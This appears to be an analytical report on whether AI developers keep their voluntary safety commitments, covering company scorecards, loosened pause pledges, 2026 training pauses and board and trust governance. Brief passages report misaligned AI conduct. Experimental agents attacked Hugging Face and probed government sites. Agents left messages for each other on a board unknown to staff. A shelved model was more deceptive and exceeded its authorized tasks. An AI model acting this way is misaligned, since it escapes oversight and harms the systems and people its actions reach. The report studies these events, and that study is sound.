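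Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their commitments, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, one commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams", and a company earned that point if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

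The 16 companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2 percent, but half of them made no models that produce either and earned most of these points by default. The half that did make such models averaged 83.9 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports average 17 percent.) All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

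The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7. The Forum has published guidance meant partly to help companies meet such commitments, so membership may have helped. But its members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) are among the largest AI developers, and some of the commitments make little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models. Wang and colleagues also found that the companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September, but this is nearly the same comparison, because the July group was the six Forum members and Inflection.

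These scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what a company does. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. A company can also earn a point easily. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its promise, since it might have tested its models and advertised their capabilities anyway. Still, the companies had at least five months, and most had more than a year, to publish evidence that they were keeping a promise to the White House, and on average they did so for about half of the indicators.

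### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and judges it more severely. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, which range from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

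| Company | White House score (end of 2024) | Index: overall grade (mid-2026) | Index: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (as Google) | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
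| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

The two sets of results rank the first four companies in much the same way, but they measure different things. The experts graded companies against a fixed standard of good practice, so a company that kept every promise could still fail because it had promised too little. Anthropic came first even though it had broken an important promise a few months earlier by dropping its pause commitment. The panel thought Anthropic's framework was still the most detailed of the nine, but recommended that the company reverse the change.

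Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It may have made later retreats easier, but it cannot explain why OpenAI loosened its framework ten months earlier. If OpenAI was following another developer's example, it was more likely the escape clause that Anthropic adopted in October 2024.

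Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in remarks that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies do not quite support this. They let developers continue when they cannot show that a model is safe. That is a weaker standard than many people want, but it is different from planning to release models known to be unsafe.

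The index has some of the same limits as the White House study. The institute could not verify companies' claims, so it had to assume that their official reports were truthful. It left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The grades also depend on the judgment of seven people with strong views about AI risk, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The finding about weakened pledges is more reliable than the grades, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

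### Promises that developers loosened

In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule to the second version of its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The reasoning resembles that behind Anthropic's escape clause. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI must first find that the adjustment would not raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and justify its claim that they are.

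The last condition makes the clause stricter than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which set no such minimum. But the minimum depends on the least careful rival, so if several developers had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above that rival's without breaking a promise.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. One of the index's reviewers judged that the company has since effectively voided that provision. Under the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability and releases a model only after an "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The panel could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release against executives' wishes. Google DeepMind has argued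 that one developer's security measures are worth much less if others do not adopt them. Its chief executive has said he would support a pause, but the institute notes that all such offers from company leaders depend on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time.

Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and the reviewers thought the company had also retreated from pausing. Meta's Chief AI Officer, or the director of alignment and risk, decides whether a model needs more tests or safeguards or is ready for release, and the board has no stated power over the decision. Meta discloses no specific thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The framework does not directly explain why, but it calls for more work with outside researchers to improve these assessments.

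Yet Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, partly because its new framework describes threats in more detail and covers loss of control. Google DeepMind similarly expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and some internal uses of its models. Both companies now examine more dangers but promise less about what they will do if they find one.

xAI is a different case, because it never made a firm promise to loosen. Its framework of August 2025 sets some numerical thresholds, but the company argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. It names nobody who is responsible for the decision. The reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A company with a policy like this will find it very easy to keep.

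At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Mistral has never published a framework, which is probably the clearest failure in the index, since it involves no dispute about rivals or the meaning of a clause. The retreats from pausing also seem hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, but a breach would be difficult to prove because each company chooses its own thresholds and can move them.

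### Decisions that cost developers something

A developer's conduct is more informative when safety requires it to give up money, time or customers. The main known cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they differ in whether a written rule required the decision.

| Decision | Known cost | Did a written policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic builds its ASL-3 defenses against jailbreaks (2025) | Work in several departments, and some wrongly blocked customers | Yes |
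| OpenAI pauses some training (August 2026) | Two weeks of training, delayed research and extra computing | Partly |
| OpenAI pauses again (September 2026) | 11 days of training and evaluation | Apparently not |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | A planned October release | An internal standard did |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (2026) | A government contract | It had stated limits, which its leaders could have waived |
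| Anthropic delays its next model (November 2026) | Six weeks, and staff moved to safety work | No |

Anthropic's jailbreak defenses, which Karnofsky credits to the company's scaling policy, are the best example of a written commitment forcing a developer to act. Karnofsky helped design the policy and so has reason to praise it, but the defenses exist, and he names the teams that had to change their plans. The burden was manageable, so the episode does not show whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment if doing so had been much harder.

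#### OpenAI's pauses

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design better tests.

The August pause followed experimental agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the unreleased Astra model might be capable enough at hacking to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and many other projects waited until staff moved them to more secure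 systems.

OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, experts told Forlini (2026) that the computing needed just to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI will not pass the cost of its new monitoring system on to customers. If the system raises an alarm and staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

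It is difficult to say how far OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* caused the pause. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Forlini reported that it had committed OpenAI to pausing at that point. OpenAI itself wrote only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold and that the company wanted to take the time to meet its own standards. The pause also covered training that raised concerns about monitoring and alignment more generally. The rule and the leaders' judgment both seem to have favored a pause, so the episode cannot show which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted.

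The timing also gives some reason for caution. OpenAI stopped after a serious and embarrassing security failure, when it had to repair its systems anyway, and it announced in the same post that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI was delaying Astra. By September 11, the model was out, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), and was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power.

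In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, while Anthropic, according to The Next Web, said it did not need to slow down. A few weeks later, OpenAI still had more demand than it could serve. A leading developer can evidently pause this briefly without losing its place, which weakens one argument against pausing alone, but the episode is little evidence about a pause of a year. Siddiqui also reported that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a longer voluntary pause with rival companies.

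OpenAI then paused again without waiting for its rivals. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause from September 20 to October 1. The pause covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so some of the burden continues. No published rule seems to have required this pause. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

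The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. This was a more direct sacrifice than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product close to release and had no obvious need to repair anything first. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two of sales of a newer model.

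OpenAI appears to have based this decision on an internal standard rather than its published thresholds, which mostly concern a model's capabilities, not its honesty. The decision reflects well on the leaders' priorities that autumn, but it does little to make the written policy more credible. Outsiders did not know the standard before OpenAI applied it, and they might not have known if OpenAI had lowered it.

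#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept a different kind of commitment in early 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of limits it had voluntarily set on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. It also risked its relationship with a government that could regulate it or restrict its sales.

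The refusal came at about the same time that Anthropic removed its pause commitment, so the same leaders kept one expensive promise and dropped another. One difference is that what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing was fairly clear and limited, whereas a pause might have lasted for years. Another is that refusing achieved something even if a rival took the contract, because Anthropic would not be supplying the technology for uses it considered wrong. A pause is supposed to make the world safer, and Anthropic had come to doubt that it would. The refusal is strong evidence that the company will put some values ahead of revenue, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a promise whose benefits depend on what its competitors do.

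The limits also permitted a great deal. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The index's reviewers criticized the company for "questionable military engagements". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all relaxed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic held to the narrower limits that replaced its ban, but it cannot be sure that a customer respects those limits if it does not know how the customer uses its model.

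### Whether staff can raise a breach

Outsiders often learn of a broken commitment only because an employee reports it, either to them or to someone inside the company who can act. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal had reported that the researchers allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information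 was.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

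Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the fired researchers addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

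The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who share secrets, even with a trusted evaluator, and OpenAI may be unable to explain the dismissals without revealing more secrets. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who cannot tell which conversation with METR broke the rules may talk to METR less, and its investigations depend partly on candid staff. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules about what employees may share with evaluators, and by asking someone independent to review the case.

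The law may not help much in a case like this one. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but an outside evaluator such as METR belongs to neither group.

Evidence from other companies is mixed too. When the Future of Life Institute compiled its index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. The reviewers praised the better policies for offering anonymous channels and covering violations of safety frameworks, but even the top-scoring companies got zero or close to it for how they would investigate reports and check that the system worked. The reviewers also found that practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match policy. Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and Google DeepMind faced complaints of retaliation. Not all of these cases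 concerned AI safety, but an employee deciding whether to report a dangerous model would probably consider them.

### What the record leaves out

No leading developer is known to have kept a safety commitment when doing so threatened its position. The 2026 pauses with known dates lasted between 11 days and six weeks, and the shelved model had a successor within about two months. Anthropic removed its most demanding promise before having to keep it. The record shows that some developers will accept moderate losses for safety, at least when their leaders are worried, but not what they would do if the losses were much larger.

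Counting broken promises would also give a misleading ranking. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks of their own, so they have fewer specific promises to break than Anthropic, which has published many that critics can quote. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the retreat of the four leading developers as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding, which seems right. But their retreat does not make companies that never joined that system more trustworthy.

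Some breaches never become public, and a company may not know about all of its own. Forlini reported that for months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on a board that employees did not know existed. At the time, the company was not monitoring every training run in which models used tools. The institute's panel gave OpenAI the best marks of any company for risk assessment, but the institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index on June 3, 2026, the month before the attack.

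## Whether board structures protect a company's mission

Executives announced and defended the known pauses of 2026, so those pauses do not show what happens when executives want to continue and somebody else in the company wants to stop. Mission-protecting structures exist for that situation, and they give people who will not profit from a release the power to overrule those who will. An executive who owns shares may sincerely come to believe that a risky model is safe enough, but a director without shares has less reason to agree and can hold the company to its earlier commitment.

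A director needs more than legal power to halt dangerous work. She has to hear about the danger in time, preferably from someone other than the executives she is supposed to check. She also has to be independent of them, which depends on who chose her, who can remove her, and her financial interests. Employees have to go along with the decision too, because the board cannot stop engineers from leaving after it orders a halt.

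### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. The board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and investors could not vote out its members.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman a job running a new research group. More than 700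 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. By Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had removed him left the board.

Nobody had used a legal power to overrule the directors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could offer the staff the same work elsewhere, so they had little to lose by resigning. Many employees also owned equity. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

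According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The directors could have acted on that view and held out, but if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued in a company with no nonprofit board.

Money may not have been the employees' main motive. Many of them trusted Altman, and the directors had given them no reason to change their minds. The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

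It is also unclear how much the episode reveals about safety decisions. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, describes the dismissal as a response to safety concerns, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous. The episode does show that a board can lose to its own staff and its main supplier within five days, even when it has the legal authority to act.

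### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26 percent of the equity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to object on several conditions:

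- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- On matters of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require changes to safety procedures. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not.
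- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

These terms improve on those of 2023 in one important respect. The old board's most obvious option was to fire the chief executive, which turned a disagreement into a fight over the whole company. The committee can block one model without removing Altman, so the staff would have much less reason to revolt.

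The committee's independence is harder to judge. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Both can therefore follow the business without being responsible for its profits. But many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest in the company, because its 26 percent stake pays for its charitable work. A halt that lowered OpenAI's value would reduce the foundation's assets.

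Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. The committee can then intervene. Management publicly supported OpenAI's halts in 2026, so they are a poor test of this power, whatever the committee did in private. The committee's explicit power is to halt releases, so it did not cover the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack. The committee could have demanded stricter procedures for such experiments, but only if it knew enough about them.

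### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explained the advantage using Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a benefit corporation could have taken that worry into account. They may put the mission first but seldom have to, and they have wide latitude in deciding what benefits the public.

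The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to choose directors who will use that permission well. Anthropic created it in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove directors. That right expanded in stages and now covers four of the seven seats. The trust has up to five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

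Until recently, the trust's appointees had seldom formed the board majority that the trust was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the directors as of early October 2026, when the trust had filled three of its four seats. The other sitting directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Dario Amodei would normally break a three-to-three tie. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and Vas Narasimhan, another of the trust's directors, had joined only in April. The trust's appointees therefore seem to have outnumbered the other directors for only a month or so between April and October.

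They probably did not have a majority in February either, when the board approved version 3.0 of the scaling policy and removed the pause commitment. The trust had no vote on that decision, though the policy required the board to consult it. The published text does not include the trustees' advice, so they may have opposed the change or thought it overdue. Either way, the structure did not prevent Anthropic from giving up the promise that disinterested trustees might have seemed best placed to defend.

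The trust's visible work has mainly been choosing people. It has appointed several directors and, in 2026, at least three new trustees: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in June and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. By late October Cuéllar was no longer a trustee, and one seat was empty. The two trustees serving with Bernanke and Stubbs run a global health organization and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That could matter if the trustees had to judge a disputed risk assessment, though it should help that they can now commission outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

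The trust cannot directly block the release of a model. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the company's filing to go public explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and replace directors, and Anthropic must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To block a release that the board supported, they would have to find and appoint new directors, then rely on them to overrule management. The trust left a board seat empty for at least four months, so it may not be able to do this in the days before a launch.

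### The founders' votes

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, which created a second center of power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the main terms.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9 percent of the vote between them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
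| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

The Class F vote covers the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and it does not depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. This implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4 percent and all seven about 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent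 of the company, but they would still cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of Class A votes favor a proposal, for example, 60 percent of Class F votes also go to it, and it passes. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore leave the decision to ordinary shareholders, the group the arrangement is meant to protect the company from.

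It is less clear how anyone could change the trust's own powers. Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the trust agreement is a separate document, which Anthropic had not published. Under its original terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but outsiders did not know how large it had to be. Mowshowitz reads the filing as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them.

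That would be a demanding requirement if employees were likely to side with the trustees, but OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with their chief executive in 2023. The trust would be weakest in a conflict where the founders wanted to proceed and had convinced their staff they were right.

### Halting, reversing and redesigning

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
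|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a halt? | The chief executive or the nonprofit's board | The chief executive, the company's board or, for a release, the foundation's safety committee | The chief executive or the board; the trust only by replacing directors |
| Who can reverse it? | The board, which gave in to staff and Microsoft | For a committee halt, the committee, or a foundation board that changes the committee | The board, unless the trust replaces enough directors |
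| Who can change the structure? | The nonprofit's board, within the limits of charity law | The foundation and the company, after notifying the attorneys general | The founders and employees together, or the trust and large shareholder majorities |

OpenAI now has the more direct check on releases, because about five people outside management can stop one without replacing anybody. Anthropic's trustees are more removed from financial interests but also from release decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who calls Anthropic's arrangements an interesting experiment, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring executives to leave the release of a dangerous model to the board. He also described the selection of trustees, some of whom the founders had helped to choose, as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

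Even if a safety committee or a trust ordered a halt, it might not last. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This would also be useful to anyone relying on that authority for safety.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for their theory of why companies lose their social commitments over time. The theory assumes that shareholders care about more than money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bidder offers to buy a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. One shareholder would gain $10,000 by selling, but would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. With many other shareholders, the chance that her shares decide the outcome is perhaps one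 in 100,000. If she multiplies the $50,000 by that chance, she gets only 50 cents to weigh against her $10,000 gain. She sells, others reason in the same way, and the bidder wins even though most shareholders would have preferred that the company not pollute.

Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and start polluting before any bidder appears. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize the share price. The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss all take power from shareholders. A founder can write the social commitment into the charter, keep shares with extra votes, or put a board like a charity's in control. OpenAI and Anthropic have done versions of each.

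*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that these companies have guarded against the wrong people, because the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. AI developers depend on a small number of researchers, whom they pay partly in equity, and on computing power from large technology companies that are also their investors. Superstakeholders can put pressure on a company without having votes, because they can leave or withhold something it cannot replace. Microsoft and OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023. The chapter predicts that Anthropic will drift from its mission too.

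Anthropic's founder share deals well with the original problem, because no bidder can take control of the company while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote and refuse to sell. It does nothing to limit the influence of superstakeholders. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but Microsoft had influence at OpenAI without a vote on its board. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in cash. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing, regardless of who elects its directors.

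The listing could make employees more or less willing to accept a delay. Their wealth now changes daily with the share price, so they can see at once what a delay costs them. But they will also find it easier to sell their shares, and those who are already rich have less to lose from a delay.

The chapter also gives too little weight to the possibility that employees will protect a mission. The threat to resign works equally well against a chief executive who abandons safety, if enough of the staff care about safety. Anthropic recruited many people who do, some of them because of its pause commitment. They did not resign en masse when the company dropped that commitment, perhaps because many agreed with the decision. How well staff protect a mission therefore depends on their own opinions, which the company influences through hiring and pay.

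### Who can enforce a social purpose

Tallarita thinks that even if an independent board fully controlled a developer and were perfectly insulated from investors, someone would still have to make sure the board kept to the mission. It is hard to name anyone with both the power and a good reason to do so.

A detailed contract could forbid certain transactions, such as selling the company's technology or giving executives stock options, but it could not specify whom to hire as chief executive in ten years, when to fire her, or how to balance safety and business in unforeseen cases. A contract strict enough to settle such questions would make it impossible for the company to compete. The board must therefore keep a lot of discretion, so the mission depends on the character of its members, which outsiders cannot easily assess.

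Tallarita's example is the lawsuit that Musk filed against OpenAI in early 2024, claiming that the company had betrayed the agreement under which he helped to fund it. Tallarita doubted that this "founding agreement" was a contract. Even if it was, it committed OpenAI to develop its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", and the board would decide when it applied. Musk also had to guess at much of what had happened inside the company. In general, only a state attorney general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and those offices have too few staff to watch many nonprofits closely. Musk withdrew the suit that June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

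Tallarita proposes making private governance more like a constitution. James Madison argued that a government should set ambition against ambition instead of relying on good people. In the same way, a developer could disclose as much as a listed company does and give outsiders both the legal power and a financial incentive to enforce its mission. Tallarita admits that nobody has designed a mechanism for doing this and that the problem may have no solution.

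Events since then have answered part of his objection. The attorneys general did give OpenAI their attention, and they can now enforce a signed agreement instead of a vague purpose. Anthropic's listing has forced it to publish far more about its ownership and control. But few people can take legal action even now. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue a Delaware benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and most of them bought their shares to make money. Under the trust's original terms, the company and long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but no one could enforce it on behalf of the people an unsafe model might harm.

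Enforcing the conditions on OpenAI also depends on officials who have other priorities and face elections. An attorney general can compel the foundation to keep a safety committee, but would find it very difficult to prove that the committee was wrong to allow a particular model's release.

### What insulation buys

A defender of these structures can reply that it is enough for them to give well-meaning leaders time and discretion they would not have at an ordinary listed company, even if the structures do not guarantee good decisions. Anthropic announced its November delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Executives at another newly listed company might have worried that angry investors would vote them out. But according to the filing, Anthropic's public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

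Unequal voting rights do not necessarily hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison is not a fair test, because the founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on extra votes. But it suggests that investors will accept insulation from shareholders, and that developers can therefore raise large sums without giving it up.

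The November delay does not show that insulation mattered, either. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, so the founders faced no shareholder revolt. The delay would be stronger evidence if the shares had fallen by a third and the founders had still gone ahead.

Discretion can also serve purposes other than the mission. In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard call the people in charge at OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians" who decide how much of other people's profit to sacrifice. They know of only one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they think the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. One case is not much evidence about AI developers, but it is a reminder that a board free of shareholder control can still judge badly, and that shareholders who cannot remove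 the board cannot correct its mistakes.

This problem has become more serious at Anthropic since the founders gained their votes. A trustee without shares is supposed to be less exposed to temptation than an executive. The founders have executive jobs and large holdings, so they are among the people a mission-protecting structure would normally restrain. Their pledges to give away most of their wealth reduce the financial temptation, but not the wish to win a race they have spent years running. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets its AI systems to improve their successors. The founders also believe that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, so if they accept that prediction, they may see a long pause as a betrayal of the mission.

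Shareholders did not force Anthropic to drop its pause commitment, which fits this worry. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, defended the decision in public, and he was persuaded by an argument about competition and safety, not dividends. Giving the founders more votes would not have saved the commitment, because they no longer wanted to keep it.

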